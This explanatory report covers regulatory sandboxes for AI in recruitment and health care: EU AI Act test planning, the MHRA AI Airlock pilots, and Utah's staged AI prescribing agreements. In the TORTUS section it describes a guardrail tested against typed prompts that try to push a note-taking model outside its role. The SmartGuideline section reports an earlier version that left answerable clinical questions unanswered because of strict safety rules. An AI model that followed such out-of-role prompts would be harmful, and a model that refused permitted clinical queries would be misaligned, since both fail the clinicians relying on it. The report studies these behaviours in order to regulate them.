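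The EDPS found the rules on consultation between these bodies too weak. The competent authority can suspend a test because of a risk to fundamental rights, but the draft did not require it to consult the authorities that specialise in those rights. The adopted recitals partly address this by stating that such authorities should be involved "as appropriate" when a project raises issues within their remit. The start-up's plan can remove the remaining doubt by naming the equality body and the questions it will answer.

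### A plan for the recruitment tool

The start-up and the authority might agree on the following outline. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the Act or the regulation.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test question | Does the tool put suitable women, or suitable applicants aged 50 or over, in the bottom half more often than suitable men or younger applicants? |
| System | Version 2.3, for customer service jobs only; no retraining without written approval |
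| Sample | 1,600 volunteers' applications, about 800 of them suitable: 400 women and 400 men, with half of each aged 50 or over |
| Error thresholds | The tool misses at most 10% of suitable people in each group, and the gap between compared groups is at most 5 percentage points |
| Human review | Two recruiters judge every application without seeing the ranking, and a third settles disagreements |
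| Live stage | One employer and 400 applicants, only if the tool meets the thresholds; a recruiter reads every application before seeing the ranking |
| Stopping rule | Pause if the tool misses 8 or more of the first 50 suitable applicants in any group, if anyone is rejected unread, or if the model changes without approval |
| End date | 31 March 2028, six months after the start |

A "miss" is a suitable applicant whom the tool puts in the bottom half, where an employer would never read the application. The thresholds apply to each group because an average can hide a high miss rate in one of them. Suppose the tool misses 24 of the 400 suitable men and 48 of the 400 suitable women. Its overall miss rate is 9%, which is within the 10% limit, but the rate is 6% for men and 12% for women. The tool fails because the women's rate is over 10% and the 6-point gap between the groups is over the 5-point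 limit.

The sample size determines how far anyone can trust such figures. For a miss rate p measured on n suitable applicants, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a rate of 10% and 400 applicants, the margin is about 3 percentage points. With 50 applicants it would be about 8 points, so if the measured rate were 10%, the real rate could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The gap between two groups of 400 has a margin of about 4 points. A measured gap of 4 points would pass, although the real gap might be close to zero or close to 8. Halving the margin would take four times as many volunteers. The authority may decide that this is too expensive for a 12-person firm, but it should decide and record this before the test.

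The test should also check combinations of characteristics, because the tool might treat women and older applicants acceptably on average and still miss many older women. The sample contains about 200 suitable older women, enough to reveal a large problem but not a small one. For most ethnic minorities and for disabled people, the sample is too small to measure errors reliably. The plan should say so, so that nobody later cites the test as proof that the tool treats those groups fairly. The start-up could add 100 disabled volunteers and have recruiters examine each suitable volunteer the tool misses, which might reveal a fault such as a penalty for long gaps in employment.

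The recruiters who review the applications are a weak point in the design. If they undervalue older applicants, a tool that copies their prejudice will appear accurate. Removing names and dates of birth from the applications they see helps a little, as does giving them a written list of the job's requirements. The equality body could also review a sample of the applications that the recruiters judged unsuitable.

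The stopping rule will produce some false alarms. If the tool misses 10% of suitable applicants, chance alone will trigger a pause about one time in eight for each group. If it misses 25%, the rule will trigger a pause about 95% of the time. A fairly sensitive rule makes sense because a pause delays the start-up by only a few days, and in the live stage recruiters read every application anyway. Under Article 57(11), as published in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authority keeps its supervisory and corrective powers during a test, so it can act before the rule triggers a pause.

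The plan also needs a firm end date. The EU AI Act ties the length of participation to the project's complexity and scale, and lets the authority extend it. Under the draft's 30-day rule, the start-up and the authority would have until 1 March 2028 to agree on an extension. If they don't, the employer stops using the tool on 31 March, even if its recruiters want to keep it.

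## Testing before the public is exposed

The recruitment start-up plans to test its tool on volunteers' applications first and let an employer use it only if it passes. Many sandbox projects have a stage like this, when a faulty product cannot yet reject or misdiagnose anyone. The authority and the firm can use this stage to answer legal questions, such as whether the firm may use certain data, and questions about how the system behaves. Officials can often answer the legal questions by examining the product's design, but somebody has to run the system to find out how it behaves.

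### Legal analysis in Britain and Norway

The data protection authorities in Britain and Norway mainly help firms with legal questions. Neither authority's sandbox can waive the law.

Yoti, a British company, sells software that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. It joined the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sandbox because it wanted the software to work for children under 13. Data protection law gives extra protection to biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone. If age estimation fell into that category, websites would need a much stronger justification for using it. The ICO and Yoti examined how the software processes a photograph, and the ICO concluded that the extra protection did not apply because the software estimates an age without identifying the person. Yoti then extended its model to children aged 6 to 12, using photographs collected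 with parental consent.

Secure Practice, a Norwegian security company, used the sandbox of Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, to examine an AI service it was developing. The service would profile employees' knowledge and habits so that each person got suitable training against threats such as fraudulent emails. Norwegian law restricts how employers monitor their staff, and an employer might use a poor profile against someone. The project combined legal analysis with focus groups of employees and trade union representatives, and concluded that employers could use such a service lawfully if they could not see individual profiles. Secure Practice therefore used technical and contractual barriers to limit the employer to results for groups of staff.

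Both firms got an answer without testing their products on the public. The ICO interpreted the law, but measuring how often Yoti's software will mistake a 14-year-old for a 12-year-old takes a technical test.

### The AI Airlock's first two phases

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, combines legal and technical work in its AI Airlock. The pilot accepted applications for two weeks in autumn 2024 and received about 40. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the agency chose five products. Four completed the pilot in March 2025, and the fifth did not because its company became insolvent. Firms paid no fee but, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, had to fund their own tests and find their own data. This made the pilot quick to run but favoured firms that were already well prepared.

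Each firm worked with a case manager to turn a regulatory problem into a test plan. While the firm ran its tests, officials looked for gaps in the existing rules and held workshops with clinicians, lawyers, engineers and other regulators.

The second phase began in April 2025, and the last firms finished their testing and analysis in May 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) records 51 applications, from which the agency chose seven products. Three went through technical tests and workshops, and the other four went through workshops only.

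According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the firms ran the second-phase tests and analysed the results themselves. In the pilot, officials did not have access to the test data. The MHRA helped choose the questions and methods, but the firms produced the figures from both phases.

### When a wellbeing coach becomes a medical device

One of the workshop-only products shows how a product's legal status becomes harder to determine as it gains features. Numan runs an online weight-loss service with an AI coach, Nu, which gives advice on diet, exercise and motivation. Numan considers Nu a wellbeing product, so it does not have to meet the rules for medical devices. The company was thinking of letting Nu explain blood test results and remember a user's health history, and wanted to know when that would change Nu's legal position.

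At the workshop, participants judged several imaginary versions of Nu. They were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise but became uneasy once Nu explained a particular patient's blood results. They had given weight to disclaimers when discussing products in the abstract, but wording mattered less to them once they saw a concrete scenario and looked at what the product did. Telling a user that their haemoglobin is low may influence them almost as much as telling them they appear to be anaemic.

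The workshop did not produce a precise threshold. The MHRA recommends that firms review how their features work together, because several harmless additions can combine to create a medical product. It also advises firms with borderline products to contact the agency before release. Numan got a better idea of which features to ask about but did not get a ruling on them.

### Choosing the data and the setting

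A firm that needs a technical test has to decide what to run its system on. The four main options expose different faults.

| Test | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Actual cases, sometimes with known outcomes | Recent changes, groups with few records, mistakes in the human answers |
| Synthetic data | Can include rare cases and limit the use of patients' records | Untidiness of actual records, errors that the generating model also makes |
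| Simulation | Can stage misuse or an emergency | How people behave when they are tired, rushed or used to the tool |
| Silent running | Current cases in actual working conditions | Effects on decisions, because staff do not see the output |

Past data are usually the easiest to get, but they can be a poor guide even when they are accurate. DeepX, which makes a tool for assessing possible skin cancers, took part in the second phase because Britain has too few records from people with darker skin. The company explored whether foreign or synthetic data could fill the gap. However, foreign patients may differ from British ones, and synthetic images may have the same weaknesses as the data used to generate them.

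The human judgments in past data can also be wrong. Octopath's software counts dividing cells in tumour samples, which helps doctors judge how aggressive a cancer is. In a workshop example, it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and a chemical stain suggested that many of the extra cells were dividing. A test that treated the pathologists' counts as correct would have marked those cells as errors. Participants discussed using the stain, or patients' survival after two years, as better evidence. Such evidence takes longer to collect, so collecting it makes most sense where the software and the experts disagree.

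In the Airlock, "simulation" usually means a workshop in which experts work through scenarios. Firms can also simulate use with actors or invented consultations. A workshop is a good way to find out who would be responsible for a mistake, but it cannot measure how often it happens.

### SmartGuideline and invented answers

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline uses a large language model to answer doctors' questions about British clinical guidelines and medicines. Such models can produce convincing but false statements, known as hallucinations. British rules require manufacturers to reduce foreseeable risks but contain no guidance on handling this one. The pilot therefore tested retrieval-augmented generation as a possible safeguard. The software first looks up relevant passages in approved sources, and the model then writes its answer from them.

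In the main test, doctors put questions based on the guidelines to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which one they were using. Human reviewers then checked 436 answers from each.

| | SmartGuideline | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 0 (0%) | 23 (5.3%) |
| Questions left unanswered | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

This is a strong result for the safeguard, but SmartGuideline may still invent some answers. When a test finds no errors in 436 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, about 70 in every 10,000 answers would be false. The MHRA therefore wants firms to keep looking for hallucinations after release.

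An earlier version also produced no hallucinations, but it left 8.5% of 413 questions unanswered, partly because strict safety rules made it sensitive to how questions were worded. The later version could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but it still gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". AutoMedica treated missing answers as carrying no clinical risk, because the doctor receives nothing to act on. This understates the risk, since a doctor in a hurry may carry on without the guideline.

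AutoMedica also asked 1,000 questions ten times each to see whether the answers changed. The wording varied, but the meaning mostly stayed the same. Consistency matters to a regulator because one correct answer is weak evidence if the next doctor to ask the same question may get a different one.

The agency recommends that guidance encourage retrieval from approved sources, and that firms repeat their safety tests after changing a model, in case a change that reduces made-up information also leads to more missing answers. The comparison with ChatGPT-4o supports this recommendation, but it does not show that SmartGuideline is better than the way doctors work now, because there was no time in the pilot to compare it with a doctor looking up the guideline by hand.

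### Can one model check another?

Philips wanted to test a tool that writes the summary at the end of a radiology report. A good test needs many unusual cases, so the company had a language model generate 4,000 synthetic reports, based on records from an American hospital. It then used another language model to score the summaries, because radiologists could not read them all. The regulatory question was whether the MHRA could accept test results when one model had generated the reports and another had scored the summaries.

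Two radiologists checked 70 of the judge's assessments. Each gave a verdict on every assessment, which makes 140 verdicts for each quality.

| Quality of the summary | Radiologists' verdicts that agreed with the judge |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 84% |
| Support from the report | 78% |
| Accuracy | 75% |
| Completeness | 65% |

The judge was least reliable on completeness. This is a serious weakness because a summary can read well even when it leaves out a tumour. The judge also gave higher marks to summaries that recommended further treatment, whether or not the recommendation was appropriate. Some of these summaries suggested surgery, which the radiologists considered outside their role.

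The radiologists were also an imperfect standard. In a separate exercise, they compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals, and their scores showed no significant positive correlation with each other, though the sample was small and they may have needed more training in the scoring system. One radiologist could not tell the synthetic reports from the actual ones, which is some evidence that the reports are realistic but little evidence that they contain the right mixture of diseases.

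The synthetic reports were also not independent of the language model, because the hospital records behind them had been part of its training data. The model may therefore have found the task easier than it would with new records. The MHRA recommends guidance on the quality of synthetic data, and suggests that a clinically serious error should fail a test outright instead of lowering an average score. The second proposal is sensible, because a summary that names the wrong lung could otherwise pass by being clear and well organised.

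### TORTUS runs silently

TORTUS, the note-taking tool, was already in use in Britain when it joined the second phase. Its developer had certified it as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, because it is meant only to document consultations. Software that influences diagnosis or treatment may belong in a higher class, which requires assessment by an independent body. Testers examined whether statements invented by TORTUS could influence diagnosis or treatment, which might unintentionally put it in a higher class.

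The developer divided each note into short pieces and checked each piece against the conversation and anything the clinician had typed in. A language model then judged whether any unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. For example, one note recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the consultation supported this. A doctor who relied on the note might dismiss an asbestos-related disease too early.

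TORTUS has two safeguards. The Shell removes or corrects unsupported statements, and the Context Guardrail is meant to block typed instructions that would take the software outside its role, such as a request to suggest a diagnosis. The developer first tried them on simulated consultations, adding a typed prompt to each. Some of these prompts asked for a diagnosis. It then ran different versions silently on live consultations, without affecting care or storing the patients' data.

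| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with a risky unsupported statement | Live notes with a risky unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail clearly helped in the simulation, but in live use the developer found no statistically significant effect on the share of risky statements in each note. Clinicians rarely try to manipulate their own note-taking software. If the developer had stopped after the simulation, it would have overestimated the guardrail's effect in ordinary use, though the guardrail may still be worth keeping to protect against deliberate misuse.

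With both safeguards on, one in five live drafts still contained an error that might influence a clinical decision. Clinicians should catch some of these errors before they reach patients' records, but the test did not measure how well clinicians check the drafts. In the live notes, 98.9% of the pieces were supported, and workshop participants warned that clinicians may stop reading carefully once a tool is nearly always right.

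The results also depend on what the language model judges to be risky. Work on another product in the second phase, NHS England's Safe Summarisation, confirmed that such a judge is not sufficient on its own. During silent running at TORTUS, the developer protected patients' privacy by not keeping the live notes, so clinicians could not go back and check the judge's decisions. A firm could reduce this problem by asking a small group of patients for permission to keep their notes for review.

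The MHRA recommends that firms treat keeping a product within its intended purpose as a continuing duty, and monitor whether human checking remains meaningful. The time clinicians spend checking a note and the number of changes they make could provide early warnings. Neither is conclusive, since a quick check may mean the note was good.

### Explaining a recommendation to clinicians

OncoFlow helps cancer specialists prepare for the meetings where they decide on treatment. It extracts facts from a patient's reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. British device rules do not define how much of this process a clinician should be able to understand, so the pilot examined whether a more capable model would be harder to explain.

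The company used 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health NHS Trust in London, with identifying details removed. It kept 10% for testing and another 10% for validation. Simple rule-based software was easier to follow but performed badly on complicated reports. The best language model extracted the relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy. A model combined with a search of the guidelines found the right European or British guideline 92% of the time.

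OncoFlow then tried several ways of explaining its software's suggestions. The software could show the guideline passage behind a suggestion, describe its reasoning in steps, or estimate how much each fact had influenced the result. In a survey of 16 clinicians, 12 rated it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning. Seven wanted a full account of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary.

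The survey shows what clinicians would like to see, which may differ from what helps them catch a mistake. A persuasive explanation can make a wrong recommendation easier to accept. A better test would give clinicians a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations, show explanations to only half of the clinicians, and count how many errors each group found.

The agency recommends matching the explanation to the user, the risk and the time available. A regulator may need to know how the whole system works, while a doctor needs to know why it made a particular suggestion for a patient. In a busy cancer meeting, the guideline passage is probably the most useful explanation, because a specialist can check it without understanding the model.

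### Watching the system after release

Tests before release cannot reveal every later change in patients, equipment or staff habits. Newton's Tree, the fourth company in the pilot, makes a dashboard called FAMOS that monitors other companies' medical AI. It tracks the quality of a system's input images, changes in its results, and how often staff agree with it. The pilot examined whether hospitals could use these trends to spot problems before a patient was harmed.

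The company tested FAMOS on existing chest X-rays from hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow, with four people reading the images at each site. In total, they reviewed 180 reports. In the interim results, images from Glasgow had twice as many faults, such as visible jewellery, as those from Leeds. Readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed roughly level.

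The Glasgow trend is weaker evidence of over-reliance on the AI than the MHRA's summary suggests. All four Glasgow readers were trainees and some worked at night, while three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience and all worked in the daytime. The test cannot separate the effects of experience and tiredness, and one unusual reader could have produced much of the trend. Readers may also have learned when the AI was right. Including a few X-rays that the AI was known to have misread would have shown whether they were accepting its mistakes.

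FAMOS showed that a hospital can collect these warning signs almost immediately, but deciding what to do with them is harder. Workshop participants could not always say whether the hospital or the manufacturer should respond to an alert, and they feared that too many minor alerts would hide the serious ones. The agency recommends guidance on setting thresholds and on what must happen when a system crosses one. For example, a first threshold might trigger closer monitoring and a second might trigger an investigation.

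Monitoring can also govern updates. Safe Summarisation, a tool that condenses patients' records for clinicians, has a plan that lists the changes NHS England expects to make, such as rewriting the tool's instructions or replacing the underlying model. The plan blocks a change if the new version fails checks for problems such as hallucinations and missing information. This is a good way to decide how often a medical model may change, because each change depends on passing the checks rather than on a fixed timetable.

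However, technical checks are not enough for every change. If DeepX stopped requiring a clinician to confirm its results, the model would stay the same but the risk to patients could rise sharply. British draft regulations published in 2026 provide for such change plans, but only for devices that an independent body assesses. They would not cover Class I devices, and NHS England intends to certify Safe Summarisation as Class I.

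### No evidence yet of benefit to patients

None of these tests showed that patients recovered sooner, received better treatment or suffered fewer mistakes, and the Airlock was not designed to measure this. Its "real-world" tests kept the AI's output out of decisions about patients, so the AI could do them little harm but also could not help them. The MHRA states that these tests are not clinical investigations, which are formal studies that test a device on people.

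An AI tool can be highly accurate and still bring little benefit. OncoFlow might find the right guideline, but if the specialists already knew it, the treatment wouldn't change. TORTUS might save a doctor ten minutes of typing but add eight minutes of checking. To measure a benefit, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without the tool, or clinics that adopt it at different times.

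The Airlock also did not certify the products. In the pilot, officials did not review the firms' technical files, some of which did not exist yet. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the tests as a snapshot of the firms' wider validation work.

So far, the regulator has gained more than patients have. The pilot led to 40 recommendations and the second phase to 31. Independent evaluators found that participants valued the open discussions but wanted the lessons turned into clear guidance. Technical experts thought testing should last 6 to 12 months, compared with about five months in the second phase. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, which removes some of the time pressure.

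### The mental health Airlock

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA opened a separate Airlock for AI in mental health with NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) invites applications and describes the project as part of a programme funded by Wellcome, a health research charity. The project will examine how to regulate these products and what evidence NICE should expect when evaluating them. It has no results yet.

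The agency cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have turned to a chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing, which shows the need for the project. Some of these chatbots may count as medical devices and others may not, which is the same difficulty Numan had with its coach. MHRA's *AI Airlock* presents the project as an early example of using the existing sandbox for a specialist field.

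The methods will need to change for a therapy chatbot, though, because it influences what the user says next. TORTUS could run silently because a consultation goes the same way whether or not software is taking notes. Developers could feed the chatbot past conversations and inspect its replies, but they would not learn whether a distressed person would have calmed down, stopped replying or followed bad advice. Clinicians could also write difficult cases for actors to play in a simulation, including a user who mentions suicide only indirectly. These tests should come first because they can expose dangerous replies without putting a patient at risk, but they cannot show how someone who is lonely and unwell will respond after talking to the chatbot every night for a month.

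## Moving to live use in stages

Once a product has passed its early tests, the authority can limit the danger of public use by having people check the system's decisions at first, then reducing the checks as evidence builds up. Utah is the best place to study this because it publishes its agreements with companies, including several whose AI handles prescriptions.

### How Utah grants relief

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office studies how people in the state use AI, recommends changes to the law and runs a sandbox open to any regulated industry. It cannot ease a rule alone. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also sign. For health care, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors.

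Most companies in the sandbox sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which sets aside or adjusts specific state rules. A company that only needs to know what a rule means can instead seek a joint interpretation agreement, which the Utah Legislature defines as one that clarifies how state law applies to an AI technology.

A mitigation agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. It must set out limits, safeguards, what users must be told and what the company must report. An agreement first lasts up to 12 months. The office can now extend it twice, by 12 months each time, whereas its earlier agreement with the health company Doctronic allowed only one extension. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and must by law audit the company while the agreement is in force.

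### A chatbot in schools

The office's early work on mental health included an agreement with ElizaChat, a Utah company with a wellbeing chat app for teenagers. A chat about exam nerves can become therapy, which requires a state licence. If this happens by accident, the agreement, signed on 2 December 2024, gives the company 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. In return, ElizaChat needs a procedure for passing severe cases to trusted adults. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* describes a phased rollout in participating school districts.

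Thirty days is reasonable for rewriting a chatbot's instructions but far too long to leave a suicidal pupil without help. The procedure for severe cases is therefore the more important safeguard.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits what they may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The legislature meets from January to March, so few pupils can have used ElizaChat before it passed the law. Lawmakers probably learned more from the office's research than from the pilot.

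### Renewing prescriptions

Doctronic, a New York start-up, began renewing prescriptions with AI in December 2025, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). A doctor must have issued the original prescription. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a *JAMA Health Forum* article, reports 192 eligible drugs for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

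Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity and photographs the label on the bottle. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes her to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

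Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals. In Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the licensing division promises not to enforce three groups of rules:

- The ban on unlicensed practice does not apply to the AI's renewals.
- Some duties of telehealth providers do not apply, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.
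- Rules on unprofessional conduct do not apply to a doctor merely because an AI renewal carries the doctor's name, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

The relief lasts only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It does not affect privacy law or a patient's right to sue.

The office assures the public that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched". Because the division has agreed not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI, the name offers patients less protection than they might expect. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have yet to decide whether the company carries the responsibility a doctor normally would. Doctronic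 says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

### What Doctronic has to report

Each month Doctronic must tell the office how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It also sends its doctors' observations, details of complaints and a random sample of the AI's successes and failures, without patients' names. It must report any patient harm it learns about. It must also send the office a final report covering harm, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the end of the pilot.

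These figures are useful, but they mostly show whether the AI behaves like Doctronic's doctors. The other benchmarks cover technical success, requests for a human reviewer, patient satisfaction and speed. None compares the health of Doctronic's patients with that of similar patients who renewed through their own doctor. Such a comparison would also be fairer to Doctronic, because busy doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

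Doctronic's earlier evidence has a similar weakness. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI and human clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases but on the main diagnosis in only 81%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug that a patient has taken for years.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked in a letter for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board.

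Their medical objection was that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. A doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. A patient who keeps renewing without a proper assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that the AI asked the questions a doctor would ask, and that patients still had to see a clinician regularly. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The officials denied any financial interest in the outcome and invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

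The reply gave a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, when doctors were checking everything, but it was less convincing about the later phases, in which the AI would act first. It also did not dispute that the board had been left out. The state has since corrected this. A working group from the board now meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals, and applicants must revise their plans in response to comments from the group and other clinicians.

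Patients' records are central to the board's concern, though its letter did not mention them. The AI relies heavily on what patients say about themselves. Lisinopril can raise potassium to a dangerous level without obvious symptoms, so a patient may feel well and not know that her last blood test was abnormal. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up this question in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which weighs the benefits of access to health records against the information usually available when an American doctor renews a prescription. What doctors usually have is a fair baseline for judging the AI, but a poor reason to accept a missing blood test for a drug that requires one.

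The office also tightened the test for reducing oversight. Originally, Doctronic could leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total. Its list included vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner, and a mistake with apixaban can cause a stroke or severe bleeding. If only ten of the 250 renewals had been for apixaban, doctors would have learned almost nothing about how the AI handled it. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 renewals before moving to the next phase, and the office must still approve the move. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines that can cause dependence, and flecainide, a heart drug that can trigger a dangerous rhythm.

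### The first prescription for acne

Nolla Health's AI began issuing initial prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the AI assesses the acne and, if appropriate, prescribes a cream or gel.

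Acne is a sensible place to start. The AI can choose only topical treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, an oral drug that causes birth defects.

Like Doctronic, Nolla is meant to gain independence in stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's plan.

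| Human oversight | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | First 250 patients in the original plan, now 250 renewals per drug group | First 100 patients, with two doctors approving each prescription |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients in the original plan | Up to 500 patients, at least once a week |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

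Nolla's first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It isn't clear whether the second stage's 500 patients include the first 100, though in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the stage covers roughly the next 500.

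A severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours. Doctors then go back to approving all of the AI's prescriptions in advance. This is one of the best features of the scheme, because patients are protected again before officials have to establish the cause.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from selling patients' data or using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. But its general clause on lawsuits preserves legal remedies only for users who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's covers any harm. The office says patients keep all their usual remedies, so it should change the clause to match.

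### What 100 clean cases can prove

If doctors find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error may not have come up yet.

If the AI makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

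When p is small, the solution is close to:

p = 3 / n

The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 clean cases and about 0.6% after 500. The 0.7% bound for SmartGuideline's 436 answers comes from the same rule.

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

A system that makes a serious error in one case in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 cases without one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. The second stage is therefore a much stronger test than the first, but when the doctor finds an error in that stage, the patient may already be using the cream.

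Neither stage can provide much evidence about a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. With 500 cases, the pilot would have a 95% chance of missing it. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30,000 cases without the harm. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors reviewed 10% of them, reviewing that many would take 25 years. Reports of side effects could reveal the problem sooner if patients connect the harm with the drug and tell somebody.

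A bound of 3% may be acceptable for an acne cream, where a mistake usually causes a rash or wastes a few weeks, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner. The authority should first decide how much harm it could tolerate, then calculate the number of cases needed, rather than start from a convenient number.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and similar to future ones. If only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, a perfect record among them is compatible with an error rate of 45% for people with dark skin. And if Nolla replaces its model after 400 patients, those cases are much weaker evidence about the new version.

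The 95% agreement target also needs care because it counts every disagreement equally. Five disagreements about the strength of a cream are much less serious than five missed pregnancies, but either would meet the target in 100 cases. Nolla must also show that the AI never ignored one of its compulsory exclusions, which covers some of the worst mistakes. With only 100 cases, a measured agreement of 95% is compatible with a true rate between about 89% and 98%.

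### Why doctors may miss the AI's errors

The 3/n rule counts only errors that the reviewers notice. If they catch half of the serious ones, the upper bound doubles to 6% after 100 clean cases and 1.2% after 500. More generally, if reviewers catch a share s of serious errors, the bound is about:

3 / (s × n)

Doctors can miss errors because they see the same information as the AI. If a patient forgets to mention that she is trying to become pregnant, neither the AI nor the doctor will find it in the questionnaire. A blurred photograph can mislead both.

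The reviewing doctors may also be influenced by the AI's answer. A doctor who reads "mild acne, azelaic acid" before looking at the photographs may look for reasons to agree. As with TORTUS's notes, a long run of good results may also make the doctor less careful. A high agreement rate could then mean either that the AI is accurate or that doctors aren't checking its answers carefully.

Nolla's use of two doctors helps with ordinary lapses. If each misses 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. But if the fact needed to catch an error is not in the file, a second doctor won't help.

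The state could measure this problem by slipping a few invented cases with known errors into the doctors' queue. If the doctors catch only six out of ten errors, the office knows that the agreement rate makes the AI look more accurate than it is. Doctors could also record their own choice before seeing the AI's, and a dermatologist could examine a random group of patients in person. These checks would cost little in a pilot of a few hundred people.

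The lack of adverse events in Nolla's first stage is even weaker evidence. Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient receives it, so patients may have been safe because the doctors caught the AI's mistakes. The office should decide whether to advance to the next stage based mainly on what the doctors had to correct.

### Real-world testing under Article 60

The EU AI Act has its own rules for testing on people. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the participant agree on the safeguards. Article 60 allows providers to test certain high-risk systems outside a sandbox, but only on conditions the Act sets.

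If the recruitment start-up skips the sandbox and tests its CV-ranking tool with an employer, it must first send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the start-up may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. An overworked authority could therefore approve a plan that nobody there has read. Utah never treats a lack of response as approval. The test may last up to six months, and the start-up can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

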